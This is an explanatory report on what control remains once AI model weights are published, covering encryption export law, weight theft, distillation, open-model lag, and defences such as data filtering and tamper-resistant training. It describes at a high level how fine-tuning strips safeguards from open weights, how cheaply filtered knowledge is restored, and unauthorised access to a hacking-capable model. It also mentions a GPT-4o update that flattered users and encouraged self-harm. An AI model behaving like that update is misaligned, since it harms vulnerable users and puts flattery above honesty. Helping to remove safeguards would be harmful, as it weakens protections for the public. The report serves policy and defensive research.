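After the Second World War, the United States legally classified nearly all encryption as a munition. Companies needed a State Department licence for each export sale, naming the product and the customer. Approval could take weeks or months. The legislative attorney Grimmett (2001) explains in *Encryption Export Controls* that the department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product in another country.

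In 1992 the US government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion keys. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The government's own standard used 56-bit keys, which allowed 65,536 times as many, so the same computer would have needed around 5,500 years.

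The export controls had a large effect on big companies. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to develop one version with strong encryption for customers at home and another with weak encryption for everyone else. The controls therefore also kept strong encryption out of products sold in the United States, where it was legal. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

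The policy worked much less well against people who gave software away. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and released it for free in the United States. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and someone else reportedly sent it abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, and the Justice Department closed the case in late 1995 without bringing charges.

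Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a buyer abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The government took no action against the book. It held that people needed a licence to export source code in electronic form but not on paper.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to post it online. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, he sued over the licensing rules in February 1995, and in April 1996 a district judge ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment. The judge later held that the rules were a prior restraint, an unlawful requirement to get permission before speaking.

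Late in 1996 the government moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Department of Commerce, whose rules were somewhat looser. But those rules still counted putting controlled software on a website as an export unless the site took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Unlike other code that machines read, Snuffle's was "text intended for human understanding". The dissenting judge replied that source code is mainly a device for making computers do things, and that most people use encryption code to protect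 their messages, not to express ideas.

The court withdrew its decision that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and neither view became settled law. In January 2000, before that could happen, the government changed the rules. Key length largely stopped mattering, most retail products needed only a single technical review, and people who posted free source code only had to notify the government. The next month, the Department of Commerce told Bernstein that he could post Snuffle. He argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the district judge held that he no longer had standing to sue.

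Diffie and Landau give several reasons why the government backed down. The internet had made encryption essential for business, and foreign competitors were ready to sell it. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security. A bill to relax the rules had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and Vice President Al Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. They also emphasise that the controls were hard to apply to open-source software. The controls relied on each program having an identifiable manufacturer, but loose groups of programmers around the world were sharing open-source code for free.

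Published weights fit that last description in one respect, since anyone with a copy can pass it on. The free-speech argument is harder to apply to them. A person wrote Snuffle's code for other people to read, but nobody writes a model's weights, and nobody can learn what the developer meant by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. A developer could reply that scientists do study weights and publish them to share results. The Bernstein rulings didn't deal with anything like model weights, and the most favourable one has no legal force.

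### Gun blueprints

A more recent case suggests that some American courts may be less sympathetic to code as speech. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them 100,000 times in two days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. The State Department then told the company to treat the files as subject to arms-export rules. Defense Distributed took them down, but copies were already on other sites.

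In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed sued, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that the court set out a new five-factor test for deciding whether the amendment covers a piece of code.

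The company lost because it hadn't explained enough about what its files were and how people used them, so the court didn't hold that every gun blueprint is unprotected. In April the court declined to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed has since asked the Supreme Court to hear it (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*), and New Jersey's law stays in force in the meantime. If courts applied the same approach to weights, a developer would probably have to show that it published them at least partly to communicate something.

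Such a law does affect publishers that a state can identify and punish. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses to send files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. But anyone who kept the 2013 files can still pass them on.

Two states now have laws aimed at the printers themselves. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a New York law signed in May. The law directs experts to set standards for software that would compare each design with a library of gun parts and block anything too similar. The requirement to install the software will start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the experts decide the technology isn't ready. California followed with a law in the autumn. According to Udinmwen's *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026), it exempts existing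 printers, and its main requirement can't take effect until there is a technical standard.

Screening 3D printing designs is much like screening DNA orders. Both checks happen just before a design is made into an object, and someone may get past either by altering the design. But DNA suppliers are specialist companies, while the world has more than 3 million 3D printers, some costing only a few hundred dollars. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will change their designs or print them elsewhere.

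### Does control end at publication?

A model is essentially a file, and the software people need to run it also consists of files.

The second premise is right that copies are exact and cost little to make, but copying can sometimes be detected. Sites such as Hugging Face count downloads, people sharing a torrent can see each other's network addresses, and Meta probably had the means to trace its leaker. Copying a model onto a hard drive and carrying it away leaves no such trail. More importantly, knowing who has a file doesn't enable anyone to take it back.

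The claim that people can use a copy without rare materials or skills depends on the size of the model. It holds for a model small enough to run on a laptop, and it nearly held for the largest leaked Llama. It is much weaker for K3, which takes half a million dollars' worth of chips to run. A private person who ordered that many would stand out.

Renting the chips is far cheaper. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for the slightly older H100, the 16 that K3 needs would cost $32 an hour, which many people could afford for an afternoon. But the cloud company renting them out can ask who the customer is, as a DNA supplier can. It has less to check, though, because a DNA order contains the sequence that might be dangerous, whereas the same K3 weights can help with tax returns or with malware. To tell the difference, the company would have to watch what the customer did with the model.

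This obstacle may not last for any particular model. Llama's largest version needed eight chips when it leaked, but within days it could run on one, and newer chips have more memory. In a few years, a university department could run a model that needs a small data centre this year, and the weights will still be in circulation.

The conclusion is therefore too broad. Once a model is published, no one can recall the copies or decide who gets them. If the model is small, hardly any control over its use remains. Some control remains over a larger model as long as it needs hardware that only a limited number of companies own, and companies that host it are still subject to the law.

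Encryption is also an awkward precedent for anyone who wants new controls. The American rules worked best while American companies dominated the market, and lost much of their effect once people could get strong encryption from other countries. Most of the largest open-weight models already come from China, so an American rule against publishing weights would face the same problem from the start.

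## Theft, imitation and independent reproduction

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose its lead if someone steals them, trains another model on the answers of the developer's model, or independently builds an equally capable model. A thief gets an exact copy immediately, while imitation and independent reproduction take longer and produce a different model with similar abilities.

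### Theft

The American research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting model weights. It explains that weights are the natural target for theft because they are the product of all the expensive work of making a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. To use stolen weights, a thief would need only chips, which RAND estimates would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run, and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. An engineer could remember the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

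The size of the weights helps defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice. If a company limited traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit per second, a file the size of Kimi K3's would take 130 days to send, against about three hours at 1 gigabit per second. The limited connection could still carry about 30,000 tokens a second of answers to customers, because those are only text. The limit would not stop someone from copying the weights to a hard drive and carrying it out of the building.

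RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, ranging from stolen passwords and out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. Its experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed much more about what the best-resourced states could do. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model, Meta's first Llama, and arguably a second, from Mistral in January 2024. In both cases the files came from someone who had legitimate access to a copy. No theft by a government is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since many of the national security experts said the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public.

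The report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the very best of those organisations |

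*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which would not stop a determined government. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security staff, puts most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

Some companies have adopted parts of level 4. Anthropic restricts which programs can run on its systems and limits outgoing traffic, although it enforces the traffic limit through the network instead of the hardware that level 4 calls for. The essay also lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on the day Anthropic began offering it to selected organisations. Using the model is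 much less serious than getting its weights, because Anthropic could still shut the group out.

### Imitation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. In the original method, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × log(student's probability for the same token)

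The sum runs over all the tokens the teacher could have produced. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 per cent and Sydney 8 per cent, so the student also learns that Sydney is a more likely wrong answer than Paris.

An outsider who uses a closed model usually sees only the finished text. The sum then has only one term, for the token the teacher wrote, and the method becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a model's answers. People call this distillation too. It works because a strong model's answers can include worked solutions, which are expensive to get from human experts.

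DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1. It used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the results on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

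| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than guessing, which gets 25 per cent. A developer could therefore pick a test that makes distillation seem to lose almost no ability.

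The dispute with Chinese developers began in earnest after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, called the evidence substantial. That September, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying base model contained many answers from those models, so the base model might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly.

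In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, 10 million would total 100 billion tokens, more than twice what Ai2 used for all the post-training of its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Google has complained as well. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it reasons.

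Outsiders have little evidence with which to judge these claims. Some have compared the words that different models overuse, and the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI newsletter, isn't sure how much weight to give this, because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

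Ho mainly asks whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power, which is roughly the position of many Chinese and open-model developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements must account for part of that. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Ho weakly guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

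Two things limit imitation. Learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning on the imitating model's own answers, so its developer still has to build and run that training. The original model's owner can also refuse service to suspected imitators or keep its best model for selected customers, though a company that sells answers loses revenue by withholding that model from everyone else.

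### Reproduction as training gets cheaper

A later developer can reach the same level without the weights or the answers, because training to any given level gets cheaper. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe how this spreads abilities in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less arithmetic for the same result. If h is the yearly improvement in chips and a the yearly improvement in algorithms, then

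cost after t years = original cost ÷ (h × a)ᵗ

Suppose that h is 1.4 and a is 3, so costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $24 million to match after one year and $5.7 million after two. More developers can then afford to match it, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a company that still has $100 million to spend after a year can train a better model, because its money buys what $420 million would have bought a year earlier. Abilities can therefore spread widely while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

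Under the same assumptions, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would lag by 1.6 years (log 10 ÷ log 4.2). In practice, developers have often caught up much faster. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability in January 2026. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took perhaps eleven times as many operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would take more than two years to reduce the operations needed by that much. The operation count for GPT-5 is speculative, and OpenAI must have finished training it some time before the release. Still, the mismatch is big enough to suggest that followers get help from distillation, other people's ideas, or both.

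A general idea of how a system works can be enough to start reproducing it. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of learning that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 worked. The team knew the general design but not the details, and used perhaps half as much compute. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Similarly, several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

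Ideas are also harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. The bandwidth limits that protect weights do not prevent these leaks.

Ho doubts that copying ideas helps smaller developers catch up much with the leaders, because the leaders can copy too, especially from open models. Followers also have to work out which ideas are worth using. MiniMax and Zhipu still used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Even a developer that knew a rival's whole training recipe on the day the model launched might need three months for its own run.

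### How far open models trail

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match each score that closed models had reached since 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though the headline gave it as three. The delay varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in 2024 the largest Llama 3.1 model briefly matched the best closed model.

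Epoch AI used a different calculation for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. By this measure, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

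Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released the previous November. On those scores alone, K2.6 was five months behind when it appeared, though the gap was shorter if its true score was a little higher than the estimate. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points is equivalent to nearly seven months. The stricter figure of six months therefore seems closer to what most people would mean by "behind".

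A separate comparison covered 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight private, with questions that aren't openly available. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model passed each threshold the first open one did. By this measure, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

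The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train on problems that resemble the public tests, and makers of open models may do this more. Some of the difference could also come from the hosting companies that ran the open models for some of the private tests, since a badly configured copy scores lower. But the gap between open and closed models may be even larger on everyday work, because the big closed laboratories have more paying customers to learn from.

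*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured open models' lag in cyber ability using 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

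That made the gap appear to be closing, but both comparisons were with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. These results fit the lower half of the range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in May, when he said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

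| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

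People also disagree about the trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models have caught up about twice as fast with each new generation of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 to pass Opus 4.5, which many regard as the first reliable agent. The 17-benchmark comparison instead found that the gap has grown since January 2025. Both could be right, because Cloutier and colleagues stop counting when an open model matches the first closed model of a new kind, and by then the closed developers may have released something much better. They also admit that they still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their combined score.

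All these estimates count from public release, so they miss models that closed developers have finished but not released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. DeepSeek-V2 matched it 14 months after that release, so the lag behind OpenAI's internal model was about 21 months. Open developers also have unreleased models, so the correction should be the closed developer's release delay minus the open developer's. This is probably still positive, because the leading closed companies spend longer on safety testing and sometimes hold back their most capable models. The lag after public release may matter more to defenders preparing for an ability to become widely available, unless the developer gives them early access.

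### The lead that GPT-3's makers expected

In October 2020, four months after OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss it. In *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) report that participants thought developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. The participants wanted the leading laboratories to use that time to set norms for everyone else.

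The guess was about right for a rich competitor. DeepMind's Gopher dates from December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, and it outperformed GPT-3 on most of the tests DeepMind ran. But DeepMind didn't announce Gopher for another year. In August 2021, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released the first GPT-3 rival of similar size that customers could use through an API.

Open models took much longer. Meta offered a model of GPT-3's size to researchers on request in May 2022, and anyone could download BLOOM from that July, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper. Neither was clearly better than GPT-3. In February 2023 Meta reported that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth as many parameters.

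## What a developer can still control after publishing the weights

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, ban people, correct faults and withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI had no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

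| Power | Company that hosts the model | Developer that has published the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor use | Can log every request | Sees download counts and its own service, but no private copies |
| Ban users | Can close an account | Can close accounts on its own service only |
| Correct a fault | Changes the model once for everyone | Can publish a new version, which nobody has to use |
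| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can delete its own files, but not anyone else's |

A developer cannot monitor a private copy or stop its owner from using it. It has more influence over faults, because it can release a corrected version that most users will prefer, although anyone who likes the fault can keep the old one. Deleting the official files makes the model harder to find and may lead hosting companies to drop it. Hosts can still monitor and ban most users of a model as large as Kimi K3, but under their own rules, not the developer's.

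A developer can publish a content filter alongside the weights, but users can leave it out. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove the safeguards trained into a model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and none kept its safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer might remove dangerous material before training starts, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. During the last part of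 training, a milder version used a small classifier to let harmless documents back in. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

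O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 updates to the weights, more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training.

Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using harmful information supplied later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer, the models could use it. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as producing abuse. The researchers suspect this is because abuse requires no precise knowledge,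 whereas technical facts come from a small share of the training documents.

They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the protection would take less than $100 of computing time for someone who already had suitable data. The data may be the real obstacle, since the test questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

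That obstacle hardly exists for protein models, because most of the relevant data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. One test measured how well the models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included them, but by only 0.071 when it didn't. For other proteins, the gain was practically the same either way. Fine-tuning on the missing viral protein families restored the lost performance, taking at most 20 GPU-hours, or about $80, even for the largest model. The tests measured skill with viral proteins in general, so they don't show how much the filtered or unfiltered models would help someone cause harm.

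Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training text and also trained models against the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the text and ran ordinary training on the rest, but every 50 steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

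| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then suppression after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

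In the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as long after suppression during training as after filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the model's pre-training data, and Glarou and Jaggi eventually undid every method they tried.

Filtering looks much weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured success differently. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions on a narrow subject. Glarou and Jaggi's models only had to match an unfiltered model that was also small and was trained on about 20 billion tokens, which was probably much easier.

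Filtering out whole documents can also remove too much, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, this roughly doubled the fine-tuning needed to restore the removed knowledge, compared with removing whole documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how hard it is to label enough training data accurately, and suggests steering unwanted knowledge into particular parameters during training so that the developer can delete them before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this could produce two models from one training run, with the complete one reserved for trusted users.

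### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to make safeguards survive later fine-tuning. An early method, TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe after them. Simulating a new attack for every training step takes a lot of computing power, so the attacks have to be short.

PATCHER, a newer method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reuses each attack. In every round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records how far each weight has moved. If θ stands for the original weights and δ for this movement, the developer then trains the model to reduce

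½ × (error on safe answers with weights θ + δ) + ½ × (error on safe answers with weights θ).

The model learns to refuse harmful requests both before and after the simulated attack. The developer runs 15 rounds, keeping δ fixed for 1,000 training steps in each.

The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After malicious fine-tuning, the model with ordinary safety training answered 56 per cent of one set of harmful requests, the TAR model answered 91 per cent and the PATCHER model answered 18 per cent. But the fine-tuning data came from the same collection that the PATCHER model had been trained to resist. When the data came from one collection it had not been trained to resist, the PATCHER model answered 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the model with ordinary training. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

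PATCHER's own developers reported these results, and such claims have a poor record. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers test them, even the best hold for only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues also broke the safeguards in the weights that TAR's developers had published, so TAR's failure wasn't just a result of how a rival team had set it up.

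### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, which they group by stages in a model's life.

| Stage | Open problems |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing training data | Which kinds of harm filtering prevents; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; which abilities emerge from which data |
| Training | How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from retrieving harmful information |
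| Testing | How to build reliable tests of tampering; which changes to use when estimating the worst case; how to find the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
| Release | How to keep the private part of a split model secret; how to make split models fast and cheap; whether special hardware or encryption could restrict a model's use |
| Monitoring after release | How to make watermarks last; how to infer which models others descend from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

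The failure in *Deep Ignorance* makes retrieval a problem, because a model with a search tool could look up what its developer filtered out of its training data. It might still be less useful to a criminal than a model trained on unfiltered data, just as people who know less about a subject are worse at searching for answers about it. Casper and colleagues know of no one who has tested this directly in large models. A developer could train the model to refuse harmful requests or could monitor its searches, but someone with their own copy can disable both defences.

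Splitting a model would let a developer hand out most of the layers and keep the rest on its own server. A user's computer would do part of the calculation, send the intermediate numbers to the server and wait for the result, so the developer could still cut the user off. Casper and colleagues see this as a possible step before full release. But attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model, and nobody knows how much harder this gets as the model grows or the developer withholds more of it. Splitting also slows a language model down, because the user's computer has to contact the server for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the model can't write more than 20 tokens a second, however fast the chips are.

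Tracing a derivative model means finding out which earlier models it came from. Researchers can already test fairly cheaply whether two models were trained independently, but the number of comparisons grows quickly:

pairs to compare = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Checking every pair among 10,000 models means about 50 million weight comparisons, and thousands of new models may appear on Hugging Face in a day. Comparing weights also works poorly when someone has averaged several models together, and even worse when a student model with a different architecture learned only from another model's answers. People may also hide where a model came from.

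A watermark, a hidden signature in a model's weights or behaviour, could help show where a model came from. But fine-tuning, merging or storing the weights with fewer bits can make current watermarks undetectable. A cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model would be stronger evidence, but producing one for a large model currently takes far too much computing power.

Few developers report working on any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documents for ten of the most popular open-weight model families of 2025. The documents for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only those for gpt-oss included tests of what malicious fine-tuning could do. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or methods for tracing derivatives, though the developers may have done more than they wrote down.

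### Model cards, use policies and licences

A derivative model would be much easier to trace if its developer named its sources in the model card, a page of documentation that accompanies the weights. An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, and a licence sets the legal terms for using, changing and sharing the model.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

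| Document or information | Models that had it |
| --- | --- |
| Model card | 498 (99.6%) |
| Safety information | 376 (75.2%) |
| Explicit licence | 425 (85.0%) |
| Acceptable-use policy | 106 (21.2%) |

The count of model cards with safety information is generous because it includes cards with only vague warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". These cards often leave out which tests the developer ran and when the safeguards failed. Popular models weren't documented any better than less popular ones.

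Chae and colleagues are most concerned about missing information on a model's heritage. A developer may have trained a model on another model's answers, or used another model to score its answers, without saying so on the model card. Someone who builds on the model then can't tell where its refusal habits came from or whether it inherited a fault.

Use policies have a different weakness in that they often don't bind anyone. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to if users had no clear notice of them. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use and share them. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence leaves no legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. By their count, 61 per cent of the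 500 models have permissive licences of this general kind.

Even a licence with restrictions may give the developer little control. Open-source licences depend on copyright, which requires a human author and so may not cover weights at all. The developer also has to find out that someone has broken the terms.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that lists a model's sources, together with a revised Apache licence that includes a use policy. Critics could object that people ignore long disclosures and that developers describe their own models too favourably. Chae and colleagues reply that most readers would be technically skilled and that outside audits could check the cards. For enforcement, the proposal relies partly on sites like Hugging Face removing models that people repeatedly misuse. Such removals seem the most practical part of the proposal. A licence can influence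 an identifiable company with customers, such as the large hosts that must sign an agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3, but it will hardly deter an anonymous criminal.

### Is an open release irreversible?

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. The usual argument is that the developer therefore can't undo the effects of publishing them, but that depends on how long the weights remain useful compared with whatever else people can get.

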